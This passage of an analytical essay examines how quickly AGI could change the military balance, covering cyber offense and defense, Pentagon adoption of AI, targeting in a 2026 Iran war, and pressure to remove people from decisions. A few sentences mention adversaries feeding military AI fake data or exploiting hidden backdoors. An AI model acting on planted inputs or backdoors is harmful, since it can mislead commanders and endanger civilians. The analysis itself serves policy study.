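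Weisiger adds that a state might win a conventional war and still not achieve its political aims. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power, and he doubts that AI propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests. If people came to suspect that any message favorable to the invader was AI propaganda, their resistance might harden. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would bring political control, but it doesn't rule out a military victory.

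### Acting on a believed advantage

Leaders base these decisions on their beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong, as Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND study, points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A government might attack first if it fears its rival is about to achieve an AGI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike is a fantasy. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a government in this position could feel an overwhelming need to attack first.

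Mueller considers three ways to prevent this. A state can protect its AGI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail. It can also threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage, assassination or cyberattacks, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

People disagree about whether slower development would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. But Brundage argues that speed itself makes companies and governments neglect safety.

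A mistaken belief about AGI can have some of the same effects as a real change in the military balance. A state may start a war and lose because it wrongly thinks AGI has made it stronger, or give up an island without a fight because it wrongly thinks its rival can't be beaten. AGI could therefore cause a war or a surrender long before any army had learned to use it well, and neither would show that the military lag had been short.

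### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case for gradualists because the weapon is software. Once AGI has found a flaw in an enemy's network and written a program to exploit it, a state can copy the program without building anything. Weisiger accepts that AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyber conflict. He still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenseless, for two reasons.

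Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have been damaging but have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use all its capabilities. Whether AGI would change this depends on why those attacks fell short. AGI would remove the constraint if Russia had too few skilled hackers or too little time to study each network, but the constraint would largely remain if Ukraine repaired its systems quickly or kept the most important ones out of reach. The historical record alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

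The other reason is the air gap, meaning that a computer has no connection to any outside network. Weisiger writes only that AGI would have no *reliable* way around one, and attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated machines at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant on removable drives. People still have to carry software updates and mission data to an isolated computer, and AGI might trick them into carrying malware. But the attacker would have little control over when the malware arrived and could not easily guide it afterwards. The malware also could not bring a large AI model with it if the isolated computer wasn't powerful enough to run one.

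Air gaps also hinder the defender. A radar that is cut off from every network can't warn a missile battery 100 kilometers away. An army that relies on sharing data between sensors and weapons has to leave many of its systems connected, so air gaps can protect only part of it.

An attacker can also tolerate more failures in a cyberattack than in a nuclear first strike. Suppose an enemy has 20 separate air-defense networks and AGI has a 90 percent chance of shutting down each one for two days. If the attempts are independent, the chance of shutting down all 20 is only 12 percent, but the chance of shutting down at least 15 is about 99 percent. One surviving nuclear launcher could destroy one of the attacker's cities, while five working air-defense networks might shoot down some of its aircraft. But if all 20 networks ran the same software, one repair could defeat the whole attack.

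Attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Defenders will have AI too, and the RAND team thinks it could help to reverse this advantage by writing code with far fewer flaws before anyone uses it. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of finding and using each flaw in a network will almost certainly get in if there are 100 flaws, but has a 40 percent chance if there are ten. Homeland Security Newswire lists the finding with the qualifications that defenses will benefit in the long term and that attackers will always keep some ability to penetrate networks. ScienceBlog adds that the AI systems guarding a network become targets themselves.

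Scholars have found it hard to say whether technology generally favors offense or defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects the arguments for each side, drawing partly on earlier work by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis, and assesses how AI might affect them. The assessments are based on a literature review and brainstorming, not trials of AI attackers against AI defenders. The paper also considers whether anyone could control access to advances in AI, which is especially important if one state gets AGI first.

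That state could use AGI to repair its own software and to attack its rival's. The rival's software would keep its old flaws until the rival obtained a similar system, or until weaker AI had found most of them. Until then, offense could have a large advantage even if, as the RAND team expects, defense eventually wins. This period lasts longer for weapons, because a navy may be unable to replace a ship's software until the ship returns to port. But if AI just short of AGI has already found most of the flaws, AGI will have fewer to exploit.

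Cyberattacks alone probably could not win a long war. Once a network fails, its owner starts restoring it and fixing the flaw, so the attacker has to take advantage of the failure quickly. The strongest challenge to gradualism is a short war in which the attacker already has the ships, aircraft and missiles it needs. If enemy air defenses and missile batteries were keeping an invasion fleet from crossing a strait, shutting them down for two days might let the fleet cross. The attacker could then win a war it would otherwise have lost, without building any new weapons.

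## How fast armed forces could adopt AGI

An attacker that already has the ships and missiles for a short war does not have to wait for factories to build more, but its commanders still need access to AGI and permission to use it. Their government has to find the money, agree on terms with the company that supplies the AGI, approve the software for classified networks and stay within the law. Gradualists expect these steps to take years.

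### Why some armed forces adopt faster than others

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, predicts who will adopt a new way of fighting based on how much it costs and how much a military has to reorganize to use it. The cost is usually lower if the military can build on commercial technology. Horowitz expects reorganization to be hardest for old organizations that define their job narrowly and experiment little.

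Rich states are better placed to adopt expensive innovations that fit existing routines. Newcomers have the advantage when an innovation is cheap but upsets those routines, because they have fewer habits to break. Horowitz found that many younger armed groups adopted suicide bombing, which costs little, but long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. The aircraft carrier was both expensive and disruptive. Britain's Royal Navy pioneered it but was slow to stop treating aircraft as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies made carriers their fleets' main striking force.

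For AGI, both the cost and the amount of reorganization depend on how an army uses it. Copying the software is almost free, but running thousands of copies takes a great many chips. An army might also need little reorganization, because an expert-level system can read the files, answer messages and write orders in whatever format a headquarters already uses. Navies could not fit aircraft carriers into their existing routines this way. The theory therefore predicts fast adoption wherever AGI can take over a desk job without changing the job.

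Armed forces will probably adopt AGI more slowly where it would make people's jobs unnecessary. If a commander with AGI could do without most of a 500-person headquarters, some of the officers advising on the change would have their own posts at stake. Such changes may bring the largest gains. In its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, said that to become an "AI-first" force, its staff must redesign existing work as if today's AI had existed from the start, rather than just add AI to it (Department of War, 2026).

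### Budgets, contracts, security approval and law

American agencies cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and officials start preparing a year's defense budget roughly two years before that year begins. AGI could estimate the costs and write the thousands of pages of justification in days, but elected politicians would still have to agree on the budget. Gradualists can therefore argue that the need for agreement will keep budgets slow, but not that the work of preparing them will.

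The Pentagon might be able to buy its first copies of AGI within an existing budget, since a department can often pay for a software license with money it already has. But the computing power to run AGI across the whole force would probably need a vote in Congress. In its fiscal 2026 request, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, of which only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. For fiscal 2027, it requested close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Congress can cut both requests.

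Contracts are slow partly because officials lack expertise. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had trouble getting data scientists to evaluate companies' proposals and found the costs of AI hard to understand. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommends that the Defense Department and three other agencies systematically collect lessons from buying AI. AGI would supply the missing expertise and remove this cause of delay, although a department might not want a company's own AGI to judge that company's bid. Other causes of delay would remain. A losing bidder can protest to the GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and a buyer and a seller who want different terms would still have to reach an agreement.

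Before software can run on a military network, a senior official must sign an authority to operate, accepting the risk that the software brings. Much of this process is paperwork. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is testing AI agents that automate parts of it, and that Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, thinks generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks. AGI could also test the software for flaws. These uses of AI would reduce the approval delay but not eliminate it, because an official would have more to worry about when approving a system that can write and run its own programs.

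Using AGI widely for secret work would also require more secure data centers, which take time to build. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at the Hudson Institute that secret and top secret work has to run in an air-gapped cloud that only the department can use. War plans are normally classified, so AGI on the unclassified office network could not help much with them.

The last source of delay is legal authority. The January memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive only requirements that aren't set by statute. AGI could find every statute that stands in the way and draft the amendments, but Congress would still have to pass them. This reason for delay passes the substitution test, since a human expert can't waive a statute either. It is harder to say how much delay it causes. If most of the obstacles are the department's own rules,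 the board could clear them within months.

### What an emergency could shorten

War can make the legal steps very short. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the United States took 20 days to change its contracting law and delegate the new powers. The First War Powers Act, which became law on December 18, allowed the president to exempt agencies from the ordinary rules on contracts if that would help the war effort. On December 27, President Roosevelt used it to let the War and Navy Departments sign contracts without competitive bidding.

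An emergency like Pearl Harbor could shorten the budget, contract and legal steps for adopting AGI, because they consist largely of people giving permission. It could also shorten security approval if officials were willing to accept more risk. It would do much less to relieve a shortage of secure data centers. The United States had also been rearming for well over a year before Pearl Harbor, so the departments that received new powers after the attack already had large programs under way.

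The 1941 precedent also depended on an attack that nobody could dispute. Experts might disagree about whether AGI had arrived, so Congress might see no emergency. If the war itself were the emergency, 20 days could be too long for a defender whose air defenses might be down for only two days. The January memorandum tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which is meant to get some of the same effect without a war. This can change how officials use their discretion, but it gives them no new powers.

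### The American record in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on how quickly the Pentagon can adopt general-purpose AI is GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial chatbots. It opened on December 9, 2025, with a version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War announced in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that AI had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and in American military installations around the world. This claim is about access, meaning that roughly three million people could open the site for work up to the level of controlled unclassified information. When the Marine Corps adopted the platform, MeriTalk noted that Marines still could not use it for classified material, health records or personal data.

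Usage figures are harder to interpret. In February, the Department of War counted more than one million "unique users" (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), a measure that normally includes anyone who has logged in once. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December.

The daily figure is probably wrong. Two weeks later the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), said that just over 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil and that they had sent tens of millions of prompts in its first six months. If Michael was right, more than 90 percent of the people who had ever tried the site were using it daily. Even a million people sending one prompt a day for the last four of those months would have sent about 120 million, more than CDAO's total. Michael may have reported total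 users as daily users.

By September the site had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count is better evidence of adoption than a cumulative one because it leaves out people who tried the site earlier and gave up. But it counts a person who asked one question the same as one who worked with the system all week. Some people may also have used the site because they were told to. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes a message from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling every member of the workforce to log in and make AI part of the job immediately.

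There is much less evidence of AI's effect on the work. Michael said a report to Congress that would have taken 200 hours of staff time took five with AI. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), another official, Jacob Glassman, said a short-handed team used GenAI.mil for a report and called the result their best in five years. Glassman also said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, just as nobody could easily measure what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. The January memorandum had ordered the AI office to create measures of mission impact, but in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, Constantin (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had published no error rates, accuracy figures or assessment of quality. Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* puts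 the potential productivity gain at up to 17 percent, but this is an estimate rather than a measurement.

Any gain from GenAI.mil, even a large and well-measured one, would be in office work. Michael said the platform was for "the average employee" and not for the people fighting in Central Command. GenAI.mil is therefore evidence against any gradualist who expected the Pentagon to need years just to give its staff AI. It fits adoption-capacity theory well, since a chatbot is cheap and requires almost no organizational change. Michael thinks it spread quickly because people were already using such tools at home.

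The platform could also speed up the adoption of AGI, because a better model could reach the same desktops through the same website, which staff already know how to use. The January memorandum calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Adding a new supplier has taken longer. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported that the department announced its plan to add ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. In June, OpenAI was aiming for a July launch, but the launch came on August 31, which was 203 days after the announcement. An update from an approved supplier should be quicker, but a company that reached AGI without already being a supplier might face a similar wait.

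The rest of the memorandum is evidence of what the department's leaders want. It orders first demonstrations of seven showcase projects within six months, and gives officials seven days to justify refusing a data request from the AI office. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Despite this urgency, the memorandum's forecast is that AI will redefine military affairs "over the next decade", which many gradualists could accept.

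### The dispute with Anthropic

A government can also lose access to a model its forces already use. Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on limits to the military use of Anthropic's AI, which until shortly before the dispute was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider.

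In formal letters dated March 3, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Quartz (2026) notes that Congress wrote the two laws behind the designation to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the company replied that the law covered only the use of its Claude models in military contracts.

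Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation under the other law, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, almost a month after Hegseth's six-month period had ended.

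A more capable model would not have settled this dispute, because both sides would still have had to accept a compromise. If several American companies had AGI, the Pentagon could exclude one of them and lose only the time needed to switch. If just one company had it, the government would have to accept that company's terms, wait for a competitor or take control. The January memorandum is meant to prevent such standoffs. It orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which would speed up adoption if the leading company signed but stop it if the company refused.

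On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The new name is not evidence that the armed forces have adopted anything new. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that, under guidance to the Marine Corps, "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and the rules for buying and securing them do not change. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programs continue as before. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

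### When the second state to reach AGI benefits first

Slow adoption hurts a state only if its rival is faster. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz worried that China might reach AGI later than the United States but adopt it faster. Whether that would cancel an American lead is a matter of arithmetic. If each state's lag is the time it needs to turn AGI into a real military gain, then:

leader's period of advantage = lead in reaching AGI + rival's lag − leader's lag

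Suppose the United States reaches AGI half a year before China, but needs four years to benefit from it militarily while China needs three. Counting from when the United States reaches AGI, it gets its military gain in year 4 and China in year 3.5. The American period of advantage is 0.5 + 3 − 4 = −0.5 years, meaning that China fields AGI half a year before the United States.

| Lead in reaching AGI | Leader's lag | Rival's lag | Leader's period of advantage |
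|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 4 years | 3 years | −0.5 years |
| 0.5 years | 3 years | 3 years | 0.5 years |
| 0.5 years | 1 year | 0.75 years | 0.25 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |

In the third row, both lags are a quarter of those in the first. China is still faster by the same proportion, but its advantage shrinks from a year to three months, which is less than the American lead. Horowitz's concern is therefore strongest if gradualists are right that lags are long. If everything after AGI's arrival happened very fast, reaching it first would matter more than adopting it well.

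Which country would benefit first is uncertain because both lags are uncertain. Suppose the American lag is equally likely to be three or five years, the Chinese lag is equally likely to be two or four, and the two are independent. The United States would still have a one-in-four chance of benefiting first.

China could save only limited time by adopting AGI faster, because adoption is only one part of the lag. If American adoption took one year, even instant Chinese adoption would save only one year. That would overcome a six-month lead but not a two-year lead, unless China was also quicker at integration or production.

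It is unclear whether China would be quicker even at adoption. Its leaders do not need to win over an independent legislature, and a Chinese AI company would find it hard to refuse the army's terms. Michael adds that China has plenty of electricity and no local resistance to data centers, though it lacks the most advanced chips. But under adoption-capacity theory, adoption also depends on an organization's willingness to experiment and change, and China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Political officers share authority with commanders so that the Communist Party keeps control of the army, and the party may be reluctant to hand decisions to software. Horowitz offered faster Chinese adoption as a possibility, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

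Some writers who expect superintelligence to transform war accept that adoption can matter more than invention. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But they also point out that although Britain introduced the tank, Germany later used it more systematically. They class designing military drones as a well-defined technical problem, and adapting military organizations to AI as a "wicked" one, meaning an open-ended problem in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

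Britain first used tanks in battle in September 1916, but its head start no longer mattered by May 1940, when German armored divisions broke through in France even though the Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having tanks. However, German engineers could build tanks roughly as good as the British and French ones. If the first state to reach AGI kept improving its AI quickly, a better-organized rival might have to fight with a much weaker system. The tank is therefore a good precedent for two states with similar AI, but a poor one for a state that faces superintelligence without having it.

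## How fast AGI could be integrated into combat forces

After a contract gives a headquarters access to AGI, the military still has to connect the system to weapons such as missile launchers. Many gradualists expect this integration to cause most of the delay.

### From delivery to combat use

To integrate AGI into a brigade that defends a coast with radars and anti-ship missiles, technicians have to get radar data to the AGI and its orders to the launchers, even though different companies built this equipment in different decades with different message formats. The brigade also has to prepare its data, such as how many missiles it has left, which ships are neutral and which nearby buildings are schools. Testers check how the combined system behaves, including when an enemy jams it, and crews practice with it. Officers then rewrite the doctrine and settle which decisions the AGI may make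 without human approval.

AGI could do much of the integration work itself. It could write the software that translates between message formats, find errors in the data, run thousands of simulated attacks and tutor each crew member. But technicians would still have to mount antennas and computers on the launchers. Crews would also still have to test-fire some real missiles, because a simulation can leave out faults nobody knew about.

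Frequent upgrades make testing harder. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release. If companies released a model every 30 days and a full test took 90, the newest tested version would always be about three releases old. That lag would matter little if models improved slowly, but with very fast progress commanders would have to choose between a tested system that was well behind and a better, untested one.

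### The precedent of electricity

Ding and Dafoe base their forecast of slow change on the history of general-purpose technologies. Economists use this term for inventions, such as the steam engine and the computer, that keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and are of little use without other inventions. They argue that such a technology strengthens armed forces by making factories more productive, as well as through its direct military uses.

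Factories also show why the benefits of electricity took decades to arrive. Replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor, so the industrial dynamo of the 1870s had its full effect on productivity only in the 1920s.

Armed forces also had to reorganize and learn new skills. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the country didn't get one until 1898, during the war with Spain.

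The gradualist argument assumes that people have to invent each use of a new technology and then learn it. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could help with both. It could plan a new headquarters, write the manuals and answer mechanics' questions. If the new skill were purely cognitive, AGI could do the job itself and nobody would need to learn it. Ding and Dafoe expect armies to gain most if they can draw on many AI engineers, who adapt general models to particular military uses. AGI could do that work too. They acknowledge that some AI systems, unlike electricity, are autonomous, but they don't estimate how many years that autonomy might save.

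Even with AGI, equipment and resistance to new technology would still slow integration. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to make US Navy captains welcome radio. AGI could have explained radio to every captain without overcoming that resistance.

Ding and Dafoe's own dates also suggest that their forecast for the 2050s is a poor estimate of the military lag.

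| Technology | Introduced | Widely used | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914, on about half the battle fleet | About 40 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, in Germany | About 20 |
| Submarines | 1900 | 1913 | 13 |

Ding and Dafoe include submarines as a contrast, a narrow technology that spread quickly. But radio took the British navy only about a year longer than submarines did. Electrification as a whole looks much slower because they count it as complete only once electricity had reached a wide range of military uses. The military balance could change sooner if one or two uses mattered most.

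Gradualists can reply that 14 years is still a long time. If AGI arrived at the end of 2029 and its most important use took as long to spread as naval radio did, the change would come at the end of 2043. It would come much earlier only if AGI took over the work that caused the delay.

### New operations and new units

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies the older idea of a "revolution in military affairs" to AI. Such a revolution combines new operations and new organization, is often driven by technology, and makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. CSET looks for four components: a technology advances, armed forces build it into their equipment, commanders find new ways to fight with that equipment, and the forces reorganize to fight that way.

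In the 1930s and 1940s, Germany's army separated its tank units from the infantry so the tanks could move at their own speed. In the Pacific, both the American and Japanese navies had modern carriers and aircraft. CSET attributes the American advantage to the operations and structures the US Navy developed around them.

Before the Iran war, CSET judged that AI was advancing quickly but unevenly. In its view, AI was starting to change military equipment but had done little to change operations, and neither the United States nor China had reorganized its forces because of it.

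AGI would help plan tactics and units as well as develop technology. It could run a million simulated battles, look for a better way to use drones and tanks together, and design the units to do it. CSET points out that this planning can begin before the technology is ready, so an army that used weaker AI to prepare could save time when AGI arrived. The army would still have to move thousands of people and vehicles into the new units, take commands away from some officers, and exercise the units until they could fight together. Those exercises could also reveal problems that nobody had included in the simulations, such as tanks getting stuck in mud.

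CSET suggests watching for new doctrine and for dependable ways of testing AI. These are better signs of integration than the release of a more capable model, because an army can buy a model without changing how it fights.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The strongest recent evidence of speed comes from Operation Epic Fury, which began on February 28, 2026. Lacey writes in Small Wars Journal that Maven made targeting five times as fast and that adding Claude brought another tenfold gain, which would be a fiftyfold increase if the two multiply. He says the faster targeting made more than 13,000 strikes possible in 38 days.

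CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the US military command for the Middle East, supports the count, listing more than 13,000 targets struck by April 6, the 38th day. The multiples are less certain, because Lacey doesn't say who measured them or how.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, reports CENTCOM commander Admiral Brad Cooper's claim that AI helped shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Both men were praising their own forces' tools, but Conley at least named a specific task and gave times before and after.

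Maven proposed and ranked targets, gave their coordinates and assessed the results of strikes, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays *Washington Post* reporting. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian account of American reporting, says about 20 people did in hours work that had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks.

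Faster targeting does not speed up a whole campaign by the same factor. Some American bombers spent more than 30 hours on a round trip, according to LatestLY. If choosing a target took ten hours and the flight took 30, making targeting fifty times faster would cut the total only from 40 hours to just over 30. AI probably helped more with targets that appeared during the fighting, when an aircraft might already be nearby. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said these made up 4,000 of the 13,000 targets hit, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

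The pace of strikes also fell. American forces reportedly hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 for that period, or roughly 460 a day. That leaves about 7,000 for the next 25 days, or 280 a day. Maven had presumably not become slower at proposing targets, so something else must have set the later pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

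How quickly the United States integrated this AI depends on the starting date. Ajker Patrika's *ইরানে মার্কিন হামলার কেন্দ্রীয় ভূমিকায় এআই, ব্যবহৃত হচ্ছে যেভাবে*, a Bangladeshi report that also relays the *Post*, says the Pentagon began connecting Claude to Maven in late 2024 and that more than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by the following May. Counting from that first connection, Claude was used in a major war after about 15 months, far faster than the US Navy integrated radio.

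But Maven was much older. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) traces it to a Pentagon program of 2017 and to work by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and says it drew on more than 150 sources of data by the time of the war. The Washington Institute adds that the US military had spent decades working on technology to find targets faster and with fewer people. Claude's 15 months are therefore good evidence that an army can quickly put a better model into a system that already works, but little evidence about an army that has no such system. AGI might write a replacement for Maven's software in weeks, but the new software would also need the satellites, the secure networks and the cooperation of every agency that owns the data.

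The war's results were much less impressive than the number of strikes. Cooper said the United States met its military objectives in under 40 days, and Caine claimed that it had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defenses. Yet O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

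The war is also a poor test of the balance between great powers. The United States could have overwhelmed Iran's air defenses without Claude, so faster targeting did not let it win a war it would previously have lost. Claude reached combat in 15 months, which counts against gradualists who expected integration to take decades. The war is much weaker evidence against those who expect AGI to confer only a modest advantage.

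One strike on the first day killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, at a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Money.bg, the coordinates were old, although public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighboring military site since about 2017. An expert-level system should have caught the mistake if it had compared the coordinates with those images. To do that, it would have needed access to the images and an instruction to check them, and providing both is part of integration. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that only copies existing military tasks can make the old errors faster, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward.

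### What Chinese military writers want from AI

China has no comparable recent war to learn from, so outsiders have to judge its progress largely from what its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish. The RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from between January 2024 and July 2025, which appeared in the news media and in 16 journals that the PLA publishes or its researchers write for.

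Most of the research concerns the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The researchers want AI to spot small drones, recognize radar jamming, predict what an approaching aircraft intends to do and assign each target to the weapon that can best hit it. Many also study drone swarms. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that military researchers had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. Fewer studies cover logistics, but the press coverage of it is more detailed, and several units say they already use AI to manage their warehouses.

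The writers admit that they have too little real data, especially about underwater conditions and complex air combat, and they propose to make up for it with simulated data and methods that learn from few examples. They also worry that officers know too little about AI to ask it the right questions or notice its mistakes. This adds to an older complaint, the "five incapables", that some PLA officers struggle with basic tasks of command such as judging a situation and making decisions on their own.

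AGI would ease both problems, since it could learn from few examples and explain itself to an officer who knew nothing about machine learning. Wang and colleagues doubt that existing AI understands the world well enough to make many tactical decisions, and they say automating those decisions would probably take a step change in quality. AGI would be such a change. Facts about real operations are harder to supply. Wang and colleagues think exercises or combat are the best way to collect them, and American forces have just had nine months of combat.

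The review is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it can do. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate many machines, and no published case of the PLA doing either. The PLA may not have done so yet, or it may be keeping the results secret. Official newspapers also have reason to promote successes and leave out weaknesses. The team could read only abstracts or summaries of some journal articles, and it had no reliable way to tell which studies mattered to commanders. We can't tell from the review whether China would integrate AGI faster than the United States.

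### Whether competition will force people out of decisions

Lacey predicts that a military which keeps humans in the decision loop will lose. He includes humans "on the loop", who only watch and can intervene, because he expects AGI-run forces to fight too fast for them. If he is right, much of this caution is irrelevant, because rivals will have to hand decisions to machines whether or not they trust them, and gradualists won't have the years they set aside for building trust.

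The argument resembles the case for racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present that case as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue against it. In their illustration, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

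The same numbers can represent two armies choosing whether to remove people from decisions. A machine that nobody checks may shell its own troops or fall for a decoy, so the table subtracts an invented penalty from the score of any army that removes people.

| Cost of errors | Rival keeps people: score for keeping them / removing them | Rival removes people: score for keeping them / removing them |
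|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 / 1.5 | 0 / −0.5 |

Lacey is right if errors carry no penalty, because removing people from the decision is then always better. At a penalty of 1.5, each army does best by copying its rival, so competition forces people out only if each side expects the other to remove them first. At a penalty of 2.5, both armies should keep people in the decision. Commanders would have to estimate the penalty before the war, and a nervous government might assume that its rival will remove people first.

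The harm from errors and the value of speed vary from one decision to another. A ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile, so armed forces already let air defenses run mostly automatically. Planners have more time to check fixed targets for the first day of a war. At ten minutes per target, 21 officers could check 1,000 of them in one eight-hour shift before the war began. The coordinates of the Minab school had been out of date for years, and no Iranian action forced American planners to skip such a check. Competition could therefore lead armed forces to remove people from missile defense and drone battle decisions, while still leaving time for people to review much of the rest.

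Errors could do serious damage in a war between great powers because each side would try to cause them. Chinese military writers worry that an enemy could feed their AI fake signals, maps and videos, or exploit hidden backdoors in the software. Lacey concedes that AGI may prove brittle and collapse when it meets something outside its training data. He also expects the AGI to reprogram itself during the battle, so that it might be ten times better at fighting by the end of the first day. Nobody could have tested that version before the battle.

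His proposal would also take a lot of preparation. He wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. Staff officers would have to write into the commander's intent every moral limit that a human commander would understand without being told. AGI could draft that document and test it in simulations, but officers would still have to agree on its contents, exercise with it and revise it whenever they received new weapons.

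Competition can also shorten integration by making armies careless. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that pressure to adopt AI quickly can make militaries less patient with deep evaluation and debate. They want doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decisions. An army that skipped that evaluation might have AGI in its combat units a year earlier, but the military lag ends only when the system would help the army win. If the AGI failed in its first battle, the army would still have to evaluate it, and would have fewer forces left.

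### Connected forces and forces without connections

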